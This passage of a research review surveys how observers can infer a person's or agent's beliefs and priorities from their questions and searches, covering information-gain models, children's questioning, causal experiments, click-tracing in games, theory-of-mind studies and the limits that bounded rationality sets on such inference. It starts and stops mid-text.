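Removing complexity makes the model's predictions much worse, but removing information gain makes little difference. The full model beat the one without information gain in only 81% of the researchers' checks on their approximate calculations. Removing complexity does so much damage partly because the grammar can produce a huge number of long programs, and a model that doesn't penalise length assigns most of its probability to questions that nobody would ask. The measure of complexity also had an advantage, because the researchers designed the grammar after seeing all the human questions and it already had short expressions for ideas that people use, such as a ship's size. Complexity in this sense differs from wordiness, because in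 the 2018 analysis the number of words in a question hardly correlated with how often people asked it (0.04).

When an observer infers beliefs and priorities from questions, complexity acts like a penalty that varies from question to question. An observer who ignored it would have to attribute the popularity of "How long is the blue ship?" to a special interest in the blue ship. Even with complexity included, a single free-form question is weak evidence about the asker's prior, because the prior affects the prediction mainly through information gain, which contributes little.

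### Children's questions

People ask better questions when the range of possible questions is narrow. According to Rothe and colleagues' summary of a 2016 study by Ruggeri and others, adults who had to identify a category by asking yes/no questions chose a first question that was, on average, very close to the best possible.

In a 1966 study of Twenty Questions, Mosher and Hornsby found that six-year-olds tended to ask about one possibility at a time, while eleven-year-olds and adults asked more about features that several possibilities share. Ruggeri and Feufel (2015), in *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task*, use information gain to score such questions. Their example has 15 animals, of which five can fly. If all 15 are equally likely, "Can this animal fly?" has an expected information gain of 0.92 bits. By the same formula, "Is it the sparrow?" has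 an expected gain of 0.35 bits.

If an observer assumes that a six-year-old is maximising information gain, they will infer from "Is it the sparrow?" that the child strongly suspects the sparrow. But the child may only be asking about one possibility at a time, as children that age usually do. The observer therefore needs a different forward model for a six-year-old than for an adult, even in the same game.

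Younger children can nevertheless choose tests that fit their beliefs. Coenen and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Cook, Goodman and Schulz with preschoolers and a machine that played music when a working bead touched it. Some children saw that every bead worked, and others saw that only some did. Each child then received two beads joined together. Those who had seen that some beads failed pulled the pair apart and tested each bead separately, while the others rarely did.

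Information gain predicts this result. If each bead has an even chance of working, testing one alone gives one bit of information and testing the pair together gives 0.81 bits, because if the music played, the child would not know which bead had caused it. A child who is sure that all beads work has nothing to learn from testing them. In this experiment, an observer who saw a child pull the beads apart could reasonably infer that the child believed some beads fail, because the experimenters had controlled what the children knew and the toy offered few other things to do.

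### Which measure of usefulness people follow

A person can choose queries sensibly and still not maximise information gain. *Experience matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010) compared information gain with other measures, including probability gain and impact. Probability gain is the average increase in one's chance of classifying something correctly, which equals the value of information when all mistakes count the same. Impact is the average amount by which an answer changes one's probabilities, in either direction. The paper also considered the rule of thumb of choosing the query most likely to settle the matter with certainty.

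These measures usually rank the same query highest, so earlier experiments could not distinguish between them. The researchers therefore had a computer search for situations in which two of the measures disagreed as strongly as possible. They turned these situations into a task like the claw-and-eye example described earlier. In the new task, 129 students had to assign pictures of plankton to one of two species.

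In one version, 70% of specimens belonged to species A. The first feature had a form that appeared only in species B, in 24% of its specimens. The second had a form that appeared only in species A, in 57% of its specimens. The second feature provides 0.28 bits of information on average, compared with 0.14 for the first, and identifies the species with certainty 40% of the time. But it never changes the best guess, like the claw in the earlier example, while the first feature sometimes does. Probability gain is therefore higher for the first feature, while all the other measures are higher for the second.

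Students learned the probabilities by classifying specimens with feedback until they almost always chose the best available classification. They then classified 101 more specimens, choosing one feature of each to look at. Probability gain explained their choices better than information gain, impact or the certainty rule, and this preference was robust in a further experiment.

People chose differently when they were given probabilities in words and numbers than when they learned the same probabilities from experience. An observer who bases an agent's prior on what someone has told it may therefore misinterpret the agent's choices, since people may use the same statistics differently depending on whether they read them or learned them case by case.

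The Battleship rankings also favoured a measure tied to the task. When Rothe and colleagues fitted a softmax rule to each participant, a measure based on mistakes prevented was a better predictor of choices than information gain for 36 of 45 people in the second experiment and 30 of 41 in the third. But Markant and Gureckis found in 2012 that information gain did better in a similar game where people could only uncover tiles. No single measure fits every task, so an observer should treat the agent's measure as another unknown to infer.

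The choice of measure matters most to an observer who wants to infer priorities. Coenen and colleagues report that on some tasks people search by probability gain or information gain even when some mistakes are worse than others. Inverting a model of their search would then suggest that they regard all mistakes as equally bad, when they may care a great deal about the difference without letting it affect their search.

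### Experiments on causes

In causal-learning studies, people find out how a system works by switching its parts on and off. Each intervention is a question, and a series of them shows how a person's beliefs and choices develop.

Suppose three lights are connected in one of two ways, and a learner is trying to find out which. In the first, X switches on Y and Y switches on Z. In the second, X switches on both Y and Z directly. If the connections are reliable, switching on X lights all three in either case, so it doesn't distinguish the two arrangements. Switching on Y does, because Z then lights up only in the first. A positive tester looks for the effects each hypothesis predicts, and so chooses X anyway, because X has the most effects under both.

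Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis compared these two strategies in 2015 and found that individuals used a mixture of them. A forward model can represent such a mixture with one extra number, w, which varies from person to person:

U(q) = w × (information gain of q) + (1 − w) × (average number of effects of q under the hypotheses)

Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2016) report in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* that people in that study often intervened on a suspected cause even when this was uninformative, and did so more often under time pressure. So w depends on circumstances as well as the person. An observer who fixed w at one and saw the learner switch on X would have to call the choice a lapse or suppose the learner had a third arrangement in mind.

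Bramley and colleagues question a more basic assumption, that people keep track of the probabilities of all the hypotheses. Three variables allow 25 possible causal structures, if loops are excluded, and five allow 29,281. The researchers propose that a learner holds one structure at a time and repairs it piece by piece. Their model is named after the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, plank by plank.

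After each test, the simulated learner revises its structure in a few steps. At each step it reconsiders one connection, which it may add, remove or reverse in light of recent evidence, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the structure has changed, the learner forgets the evidence that led to the change, and only the structure preserves what it has learned.

The learner chooses tests in a similarly limited way. It first picks a narrow issue, such as whether X affects Y, usually the one it is least sure about. Then it picks an informative test for that issue, ignoring earlier evidence. The test is a good choice for that issue, but it may look inefficient to an observer who is considering every possible structure.

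The researchers first compared the model with data from 2015, in which 139 participants investigated five systems of three parts each. Participants had 12 tests per system and recorded their best guess about its structure as they went. Their tests were more informative than random ones but less so than ideal ones, and changed little as evidence accumulated. Participants switched on a single part and left the others free in 78% of their first tests and 73% of their last, whereas an ideal learner would have moved further towards tests that hold one part off while switching on another. There was a slight sign of positive testing, as participants switched on parts that had effects according to their latest guess 60% of the time, against 56% for other parts.

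These data could not show which issue a participant had in mind, because switching on a single part was usually also the best test overall. The researchers ran further experiments to separate the explanations and fitted several models to each person's judgements. The one-structure model fitted best overall, but people varied considerably. A strong competitor was a simpler rule, in which people draw a connection from whatever they switched on to whatever lit up, and remove connections to anything that did not.

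The softmax rule also fails to explain individual participants' judgements in the 2015 data. Taken together, the judgements resembled those of an ideal learner with some random variation, but each person's guess tended to stay the same or nearly the same even when the evidence had come to favour another structure. When a guess did change, the new one fitted the latest results better than it fitted the earlier ones. Adding randomness to an ideal learner's choices did not reproduce this pattern.

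An observer usually wants to infer the beliefs and priorities of one agent, so a model's good fit to the average person gives little assurance that the inference will be accurate. If an observer used Bayes' rule to reconstruct the beliefs of a learner who forgets evidence and sticks with one structure, the reconstruction would become less accurate as the log grew.

### Where the hypotheses come from

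Coenen and colleagues list nine open questions about human inquiry. The most serious one for inversion is how people arrive at the hypotheses they consider. The rational models take a list of hypotheses as given. Researchers often include every possibility the task allows, although people seem to consider only a few, and sometimes just one. Outside the laboratory, it may be unclear what belongs on the list. A child shaking an unfamiliar toy may be testing whether it makes a noise, or may have no hypothesis at all.

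The list also gives researchers room to make the models fit. In a 2003 study by Steyvers and others, participants worked out which aliens in a group could read which others' minds by planting a thought in one alien and watching the rest. A model that included every possible arrangement fitted people's choices badly, but one that compared the person's favourite arrangement only with simplified versions of it fitted well. People may think this way, but Coenen and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes choose which hypotheses to include after seeing the data. With enough freedom to choose the hypotheses and the prior, researchers could make almost any query look rational, and a good fit would then reveal little about the person. Oaksford and Chater's assumption of rarity is one of the few assumptions that other researchers have tested separately.

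People seem able to ask some questions without any hypotheses about the answer. A visitor may ask "Where's a good place to eat?" without having any restaurant in mind. Someone who reads the German word "Treppenwitz" can ask what it means without considering possible translations. Expected information gain is hard to apply to these questions because it averages over possible answers, which the asker may not be able to list. An observer can still infer that the asker thinks an answer exists and does not know it, but cannot infer probabilities that the asker never had.

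One partial reply to these objections is a model called HyGene, in which people recall as many explanations that fitted similar past cases as their working memory can hold, then discard those that conflict with the present evidence. The model suits experts such as doctors, since an observer who knew which cases a doctor had seen could estimate which diagnoses would come to mind. Another partial reply is that people sample a few hypotheses at random, in proportion to their probability. A group's choices could then look optimal on average even if most individuals' choices were not. This helps somewhat in explaining the data, but less in interpreting one person's queries.

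A similar idea may explain the gap between inventing and recognising questions. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024) models a Battleship player who thinks of a few questions and asks the most informative of them. If one in a hundred of the questions that occur to a player is excellent, a player who thinks of ten will have an excellent one only about 10% of the time. The same player would do well choosing from a ready-made list. To invert this model, an observer would need to know which questions come to mind easily and how many the player considers.

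Coenen and colleagues suggest that when people ask questions without a hypothesis in mind, they use what they already know to find gaps in their knowledge. Someone who knows that raccoons are mammals and that mammals sleep can wonder where raccoons sleep, but is unlikely to wonder where they get their nails done. A forward model of such questions would need an account of what the asker already knows, which is part of what the observer is trying to infer from the question.

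## What analysts and onlookers recover from people's searches

People depart from the rational models in many ways, but their searches may still reveal how they think. Economists and psychologists have tried to reconstruct people's reasoning from detailed records of what they looked at, and other researchers have tested how well ordinary onlookers can do this just by watching. Both kinds of inference are hard to check, because a reconstruction can fit someone's behaviour, or agree with how other people interpret it, and still be wrong about the person.

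### Clicks as a record of reasoning

In an information-board experiment, the researcher hides the facts relevant to a decision in boxes on a screen. The participant must open the boxes one at a time, and the software records which ones they open, in what order and for how long. *Look-ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul* (Crawford, 2006) describes one such program, MouseLab, as an automated counterpart to eye-movement studies of individual decisions, and cites Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993).

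The order of people's clicks can distinguish between methods that lead to the same choice. Suppose two people compare several flats and choose the same one. The person who opens the rent of every flat before looking at anything else may be ruling out the expensive ones. The person who reads everything about one flat before turning to the next is more likely to be forming an overall view of each.

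Analysts can learn even more from what people leave unopened. Crawford reviews bargaining experiments by Colin Camerer, Eric Johnson and others, in which two players took turns proposing how to split a sum that started at about $5 and shrank to $2.50 and then $1.25 if they failed to agree. According to game theory, a player should start from the last round, work out what each side would accept there, and reason backwards to the first offer. The three sums were hidden in boxes that the players could open as often as they liked, at no charge. Even so, 19% never looked at the second sum and 10% never looked at the third, so whatever these players offered, they cannot have reached it by reasoning backwards.

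### Players' reasoning in games

Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, used the same software to study how people predict each other's choices. Their 45 main participants each played 18 games with hidden payoffs, against a different partner each time and without learning the results until the end. In one of the games, the boxes held these points:

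| | Partner chooses left | Partner chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| You choose top | You 75, partner 51 | You 42, partner 27 |
| You choose bottom | You 48, partner 80 | You 89, partner 68 |

A player who treats the partner's two choices as equally likely will choose bottom, which averages 68.5 points, compared with 58.5 for top. A player who also studies the partner's payoffs will notice that left is always better for the partner, and will choose top for 75 points. A player who goes for the biggest number, 89, will also choose bottom. The averaging rule and the biggest-number rule led to the same choice in all 18 games, so only the look-ups could show which one a player was using.

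The researchers considered nine such rules and made two assumptions about how each would affect a player's clicks. Players must open, at least once, every payoff that their rule requires, and they should open payoffs in succession if their rule compares them, because clicking again is easier than remembering. A separate group, trained in game theory and paid for finding the theoretically correct choice, tested these assumptions. Their clicks included the necessary comparisons 94% of the time when they chose correctly, but only 47% of the time when they chose wrongly.

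From the choices alone, the researchers could assign 38 of the 45 main participants to a single rule with at least 90% probability, and including the look-ups raised that number to 43. Besides separating players who averaged from those who went for the biggest number, the look-ups changed the most probable rule for 16 players. In the final count, 19 players averaged their own payoffs, and another 19 assumed that their partner would do so and chose the best reply. The researchers had confidently assigned five players to a rule that discards the partner's clearly inferior options and treats the rest as equally likely, but that rule no longer fitted any player once the look-ups were included.

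Greater confidence does not guarantee greater accuracy, as seen in the hotspot game when the true search rule was missing from the list. One result also casts doubt on how much the look-ups added here. If the method identifies players' reasoning correctly, players should follow their rule more reliably in games where their clicks match it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found signs of this for the most common rules, but the overall effect was not statistically significant.

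### When the clicks and the choices disagree

Costa-Gomes and Crawford later designed guessing games in which it is much harder to match a rule by accident. Each player tries to guess a number close to their own target multiplied by their partner's guess. The boxes hide both players' targets and the lower and upper limits on their guesses. A player who expects the partner to guess anywhere between the partner's limits should choose

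guess = own target × (partner's lower limit + partner's upper limit) / 2

With a target of 0.7 and limits of 100 and 500, the formula gives 210. Its first step is to add the two limits, so the researchers expected players who used it to open the boxes containing the limits one right after the other.

Crawford reports that one player's guesses matched this formula exactly in nine of 16 games. But in nine of the games he never opened the two limits in succession, because he tended to look at his own target in between, so the analysis assigned him to a different rule. Crawford thinks the player was using the formula all along, and that the analysis misclassified him because its forward model assumed he would hold only two numbers in his head when he was comfortable holding three.

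All 16 of another player's guesses were exactly right for someone who expects the partner to use the formula above, but his clicks cast doubt on whether he reasoned this way from the start. In each of the first five games, he left unopened at least one box that this reasoning requires, and it was only luck that the omission did not affect his guess. From the sixth game on, he opened almost everything he needed.

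The researchers also trained some players in a particular rule, so that they would know roughly which rule each of those players was using. Players who followed their assigned rule accurately usually clicked as the forward model predicted. The exception was players trained to find the theoretical solution, who searched for much longer and in more complicated ways than predicted. But even training does not show for certain what a person is thinking. Of 19 players who learned one of the rules and passed a test on it, seven switched to a related rule once the games began, which lost them money.

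All of these inferences depend on clicks taking little effort. If players can easily look again, they have little reason to memorise the board, so the order of their clicks tends to follow the order of their reasoning. If a player memorised everything first, the order would reveal nothing. When clicking is easy, an unopened box is also strong evidence that the player's reasoning did not use it, but an opened box is weak evidence that the player needed it. Crawford notes that people usually click far more than they have to, sometimes out of curiosity.

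Psychologists have used the same technique to study how people plan. Before choosing a route, participants click to reveal the rewards at places they could visit. Someone who uncovers the final destinations first is planning differently from someone who checks each next step in turn, even if they take the same route. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues used such records in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* to distinguish between models of planning that predict the same final decision. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (Jain, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to measure an individual's strategy and track how it changes with experience. However, having to click for each piece of information may itself change how people plan. This was less of a concern in the payoff games, because 27 students who played with all the boxes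 open made much the same choices as those who had to click.

### Reading a detour

Outside the laboratory, people interpret each other's searches without a record of clicks. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) used short animations of a student looking for lunch to study how people do this.

A student's campus has two parking spots for food trucks, and three trucks sometimes visit: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot from his office, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean one. Onlookers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese least, even though the Mexican truck never appears, and that he set out thinking it was probably in the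 far spot.

The researchers explain such judgements with a Bayesian theory of mind, in which the onlooker has a model of how the student chooses his route and works backwards from the route to his beliefs and desires. In the onlooker's model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule and usually takes the route that best balances a good lunch against a short walk. He has no desire for knowledge as such, and looks behind the building only because a better lunch may be there.

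This inference depends on the effort of walking. Suppose the effort of the detour cancels out 2 points of enjoyment, and the student would enjoy Mexican food 10 points more than Korean. He should go only if he thinks the Mexican truck has more than a 1 in 5 chance of being there. If walking took no effort, any chance at all would justify the trip, and an onlooker could infer very little from the detour about what he expected to find.

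Sixteen participants rated the student's preferences and initial beliefs in 73 scenes that varied the trucks, the walls and his route. In a second experiment, 176 participants knew the student's order of preference among three food carts and had to work out from his search where each cart stood. They also knew that the two he liked best might be closed. When he checked the north spot, then the west, and then returned to the north, participants generally concluded that his favourite was in the west, his second choice in the north and his least favourite in the east. His favourite must have been closed, or he would have stayed in the west.

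Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations.

| Model of how onlookers judge | Student's preferences | Student's beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking takes no effort | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
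| Onlookers use only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

When the model left out effort, it could barely predict what onlookers thought the student believed. But the model based on movement alone predicted those judgements about as well as the full model, after the researchers had fitted its weights to the ratings. It did much worse on preferences and on the hidden carts. Still, its success on beliefs means the belief ratings alone do not prove that onlookers take effort into account.

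These correlations measure how closely a model agrees with human opinion. They can't show whether either is accurate, because the student is a cartoon and had no actual beliefs. The researchers also left out five scenes in which his behaviour made no sense for a rational agent, where an observer who assumes rationality would be most likely to go wrong. They themselves suggest that people may overestimate how rational others are.

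### What a query costs

Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2020) point out in *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)* that it is hard to judge what someone knows from whether they look for information, because people who don't know something often don't look if it takes too much effort, and people who do know often check anyway if checking is easy.

Forty participants saw an explorer who was about to hunt for treasure on an island and could fetch a map first or go without it. They judged how much the explorer already knew about the treasure's location and how informative the explorer expected the map to be. Their judgements correlated at 0.86 with the predictions of a model in which explorers weigh the information they expect to gain against the effort of getting it.

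A made-up example shows why the time it takes to consult the map matters so much. Suppose the map would save an ignorant explorer an hour of searching, and would save a knowledgeable one, who would use it only to check a detail, six minutes. Both choose by the softmax rule with a consistency of 4 per hour, and the onlooker initially considers ignorance and knowledge equally likely.

| Time needed to fetch the map | Ignorant explorer fetches it | Knowledgeable explorer fetches it | Chance of ignorance if fetched | Chance of ignorance if not fetched |
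|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 98% | 55% | 64% | 5% |
| 30 minutes | 88% | 17% | 84% | 13% |
| 90 minutes | 12% | 0.4% | 97% | 47% |

When the map is close by, fetching it is only weak evidence that someone doesn't know the way, but leaving it behind is strong evidence that they do. When the map is far away, fetching it makes it almost certain that they don't know the way, while leaving it behind is almost no evidence either way. An onlooker who ignored the distance would read too much into a quick check or a decision not to make a long trip. A language model's superfluous tool calls, discussed in a later section, raise the same problem.

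The calculation also assumes that the onlooker knows what the explorer expects from the map. An explorer who leaves a nearby map behind may know where the treasure is or may think the map is worthless, so the participants had to judge both what the explorer knew about the treasure and what the explorer thought of the map.

Even young children may understand some of this. In *In Pursuit of Knowledge* (2021), Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger showed four- and five-year-olds a strong puppet that lifted a box easily and a weak one that struggled. Each puppet then declined to lift a second box to see what was underneath. The experimenter said that one puppet already knew what was there and asked the children which one. Of 48 children, 36 (75%) chose the strong puppet. This is the sensible answer because the weak puppet could have refused just because lifting was hard.

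Some of the children may have chosen the strong puppet simply because they assumed that strong puppets know more. When the experimenter asked another 24 children the same question without first offering the puppets a chance to look, 16 (67%) still chose the strong puppet. The difference between the groups was well within the range of chance.

A second experiment gave somewhat better evidence. Both puppets lifted the box, and 32 of 48 children (67%) said it was the weak one that really wanted to know what was underneath. Only 10 of 24 (42%) said so when neither puppet had lifted it, a difference that was barely statistically significant. An analysis of all the groups together supported the idea that children weigh effort against information over the idea that they merely link strength with knowledge. However, Aboody and colleagues had not planned that analysis, and the four-year-olds in the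 comparison groups mostly chose the strong puppet whatever the question.

Children can also interpret a search after it is over. In *The Signature of All Things*, Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger showed pairs of pictures to 35 children aged four to six. The pictures were of dressers with different drawers left open. The children had to pick the picture that matched a person's knowledge, for example that the person knew exactly where an object was, knew roughly where it was or had no idea. The researchers report that children could do this, although the pictures showed neither the person nor the order of the search.

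### Whether onlookers are right

To test whether onlookers can correctly judge a person's purpose, researchers need real people whose purpose they already know. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, filmed volunteers shaking a closed box to find out either how many objects it contained or what shape they were. Other people then watched two silent videos of the same volunteer and judged which showed shaking to learn the number of objects and which showed shaking to learn their shape.

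In the first experiment, 100 onlookers were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the box had held coins in one round and a single large object in the other, so the onlookers might have worked out what was inside from how it moved. In a later experiment, the researchers put the same 20 small cubes in the box in both rounds without telling the volunteers. Accuracy fell to 64%, still clearly better than chance, and stayed at that level when new onlookers received only two sentences of explanation.

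When the researchers made the guessing game harder, only four of 18 volunteers answered correctly in both rounds, yet onlookers could still tell what the others had been trying to learn. The onlookers seem to have relied on the volunteers' movements. Volunteers often shook the box up and down to judge number and tilted it from side to side to judge shape.

The volunteers had to shake the box, and the researchers did not vary how much effort shaking took, so onlookers can recognise some queries by their form alone. The onlookers recognised the question, but the study did not ask them to judge how much the volunteer already knew or how much the answer mattered. Those judgements do depend on the effort a query takes.

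Droop and Bramley (2022), in *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds*, found that onlookers did worse with a less familiar kind of experiment. Players used a touchscreen to move simulated balls, trying to learn either which of two balls was heavier or whether the two attracted or repelled each other. The researchers showed 16 recordings of this play, each 45 seconds long, to 110 onlookers, who judged what each player was testing. The onlookers were right 60% of the time overall, 67% when players were testing the force and 53% when players were comparing weights.

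Onlookers were also more accurate when the player had experimented well. The researchers calculated how much an ideal observer could have learned from each recording about the property the player was investigating. Onlookers were right 66% of the time for the more informative recordings and 54% of the time for the less informative ones.

One reason may be that onlookers judged the player's purpose partly by the results. They were more likely to say that a player was comparing weights when the recording revealed little about the force, although this explained only some of their answers. Judging by results works when players are competent experimenters, because those investigating the force will usually produce better evidence about it, but it fails when their tests are poorly designed or happen to reveal something else. Onlookers were right only 33% of the time, worse than guessing, when a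 player was comparing the weights of balls that attracted each other and the first ball was heavier.

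## What goes wrong when the agent is only boundedly rational

Agents with limited time, memory or computing power make systematic mistakes when choosing queries. An observer who assumes that the agent chooses well will treat these mistakes as signs of unusual beliefs or priorities, and each kind of limitation leads the observer to a different false conclusion.

### A confident agent that looks unsure

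Suppose a program keeps crashing, and a software agent wants to know what causes the crashes and when they began. The agent is 90% sure that large files cause them, and it has no idea whether they began before or after the latest update. It can open a large file to see whether the program crashes, or it can look up the date of the first crash. Both tests are reliable.

The agent already expects a crash, so opening the file has an expected information gain of only 0.47 bits under its own probabilities, compared with a full bit for looking up the date. It opens the file anyway because it habitually tests cases that should fit its favoured explanation, as people often do.

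An observer who assumes the agent maximises information will misread this choice. If the observer knows the date had even odds, the file seems an equally good choice only if its result was just as hard to guess, so the observer infers that the agent was about 50% sure of its explanation.

The softmax rule doesn't prevent the mistake. With a choice consistency of 10 per bit, an agent that was 50% sure would open the file half the time, and one that was 90% sure would open it about once in 200 times. Opening the file once therefore favours the wrong conclusion, that the agent was 50% sure, by about 100 to 1. If the agent does the same for three separate faults while 90% sure of each, the odds reach about a million to one.

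The observer could instead allow a 10% chance that the agent always tests its favoured explanation, whatever the test is worth. The odds in favour of the wrong conclusion would then be about 5 to 1 after one fault and only 2 to 1 after three. An observer who initially thought the two levels of confidence equally likely would also be 64% sure after three faults that the agent has the habit. A run of positive tests is evidence of the habit, so more data would weaken the false conclusion instead of strengthening it.

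### How each limitation misleads

The table shows how five common limitations might affect an agent investigating the failed server.

| Limitation | What the agent does | What an observer might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Short planning horizon | Skips a check that is useful only in combination with a second one | It doesn't mind missing the fault that the two checks would reveal |
| Few hypotheses in mind | Never looks at the database | It has considered an overload and thinks it unlikely |
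| Poor probability estimates | Skips the login records because it underestimates how often they reveal intruders | It doesn't mind missing an intruder |
| Habit | Opens the first record on every list | It is especially worried about whatever that record covers |
| Forgetting | Reads the same file twice | It distrusts the file or expects it to have changed |

The difference between overlooking a possibility and judging it unlikely matters when circumstances change. If a user mentions a possible overload, an agent that had never considered one may check the database at once, while an agent that had already judged it unlikely may not.

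An observer can also infer the wrong preferences by attributing behaviour to the wrong limitation. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline despite giving up sleep to work on it. The student underestimated the work. An observer who instead blamed a bias toward short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An AI assistant that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

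### Why random noise is a poor substitute for bias

The softmax rule allows for mistakes, but it treats them as random. It never makes a worse query more likely than a better one, however low the choice consistency is. Suppose an agent that is 90% sure opens the large file in all 20 cases. Even purely random choice, the setting that makes this record most likely, gives it a probability of about one in a million. An observer who models mistakes only as noise will therefore have to explain a consistent bias by changing the beliefs or priorities they attribute to the agent.

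In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people whose priorities they knew and gave them biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. They then measured how accurately an observer could infer those priorities. When the observer treated a systematic bias as random noise, its estimate could be worse than its initial guess. The observer did better when it identified the type of bias correctly, even if it misjudged the bias's strength.

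An agent's bias can even help an observer who models it correctly. In one of the paper's driving examples, a driver who plans well behaves the same way whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so the observer can infer the preference from the mistake. In small random environments, seven of the eight types of irrationality the researchers tried were, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality, given enough data. That comparison used the most informative strength of each type, so it does not show that biases usually help.

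A known bias can make an agent's queries more revealing. An information-maximising agent values a test equally whether it expects a "yes" with 90% probability or a "no" with 90% probability, so its choice does not reveal which answer it expects. If an agent is known to favour tests it expects to return "yes", its choice does reveal the answer it expects.

### Separating an agent's priorities from its mistakes

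If the observer doesn't know how the agent departs from rationality, it is natural to try to infer this from its behaviour as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all its biases. In the case of a query log, it would also include the agent's beliefs and its rule for choosing queries. The argument has six steps:

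1. An agent's behaviour is the joint product of its planner and its reward function.
2. An observer can at best learn what the agent would do in every possible situation, which is still only the joint product.
3. For any reward function whatever, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.
4. Choosing the simplest combination does not help, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as any that fit.
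5. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity.
6. The combination that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones.

Several combinations of goals and planning could explain why the agent opened the login records first. It may fear intruders and plan sensibly. It may want nothing and follow a fixed script. It may want only to do whatever it does at each moment. Or it may want the intruder to succeed but always choose the worst means to that end. All four would produce the same log and behave identically in any new situation.

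The third step is easy to prove, because a planner that ignores the reward function and follows a script of the agent's behaviour will fit any reward function. The fourth uses a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates something. If a planner and reward function fit the agent's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function generates that behaviour, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A planner that follows the script, paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere, is barely more complex than the script, so it is close to the simplest pair that fits.

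The sixth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a reasonable account of a person must describe many biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both between cultures and within them.

This shows that a reasonable account is complex, but not that a simpler one exists. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might contain the reasonable planner and reward function. The script in the absurd combinations would then contain them as well, making those combinations slightly longer than the reasonable one. Even so, the fifth step would still hold, and simplicity would only slightly favour what the agent wants over its exact opposite.

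This ambiguity is worse than the ones discussed earlier. An observer could often reduce those by watching the agent in more environments, but this one remains even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every environment.

Looking inside the agent might help. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and think she is ahead, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think he has the better hand, judging by his confidence. If Alice were a program, an observer could read its code to see whether it calculated the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when that chance was high or low. But the observer would have to know that a variable named "chance of winning" really represented that.

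### Whether modest assumptions are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as sensible behaviour or a plausible goal, which cannot be learned from observation alone. People often agree about what others want, so they presumably share such assumptions. One could reasonably reply to the impossibility result that the necessary assumptions may be quite modest.

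Shah and colleagues tested this reply. They first assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because a reversed agent could also do that. They then tried adding a second assumption, either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what it wants in some of the tasks. Either one rules out the reversed agent.

In one study, researchers simulated agents with various biases moving around a grid. They trained a neural network to learn how each agent planned, then worked backwards through the network to infer the agent's reward. When the rewards for some tasks were known, they trained the network on those tasks first. Otherwise, they started by assuming that the agent planned near-optimally, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together.

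Learning the planner could produce better estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned only approximately, and its errors outweighed this benefit, so an exact model of a slightly wrong kind of rationality did better, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. The modest assumptions therefore removed the objection only in principle. The researchers expected their approach to improve as planning networks did, but in the meantime they recommended a compromise between learning biases from data and using what psychologists already know.

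An observer of query logs could try something similar by giving the agent practice cases in which the observer supplies the odds. If the agent runs the positive test nearly every time, whether it is 50% or 90% sure, later positive tests should hardly change the observer's estimate of its confidence. This works only if the habit carries over to new cases, and Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

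### Modelling limited computation

An observer can model the limits that cause an agent's biases instead of learning the biases from scratch. Resource-rational models, also called computationally rational models, assume that an agent does as well as it can with limited time, memory and computing power. An apparent mistake may then be a sensible way to save effort.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer how much computation an agent does before it acts. In their opening example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to find but not longer. A softmax model cannot explain this change because it accounts for how good each option is, but not for how hard that is to work out.

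In their model, each agent runs a search that it can stop at any point, and its computing budget is the number of steps it runs. The probability of an action is

P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | priorities, budget)

where the sum runs over the possible budgets. One run of the search up to the largest budget also gives the results for all the smaller ones, which keeps the calculation manageable.

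The researchers compared this model with others that explain variation differently, using three tasks: predicting simulated agents' next moves in the maze, inferring which of three colours a person was describing in a language game, and predicting people's next moves in chess. The rival chess model varied how far players trusted their first impressions over further search.

| Task | Rival model | Computing-budget model |
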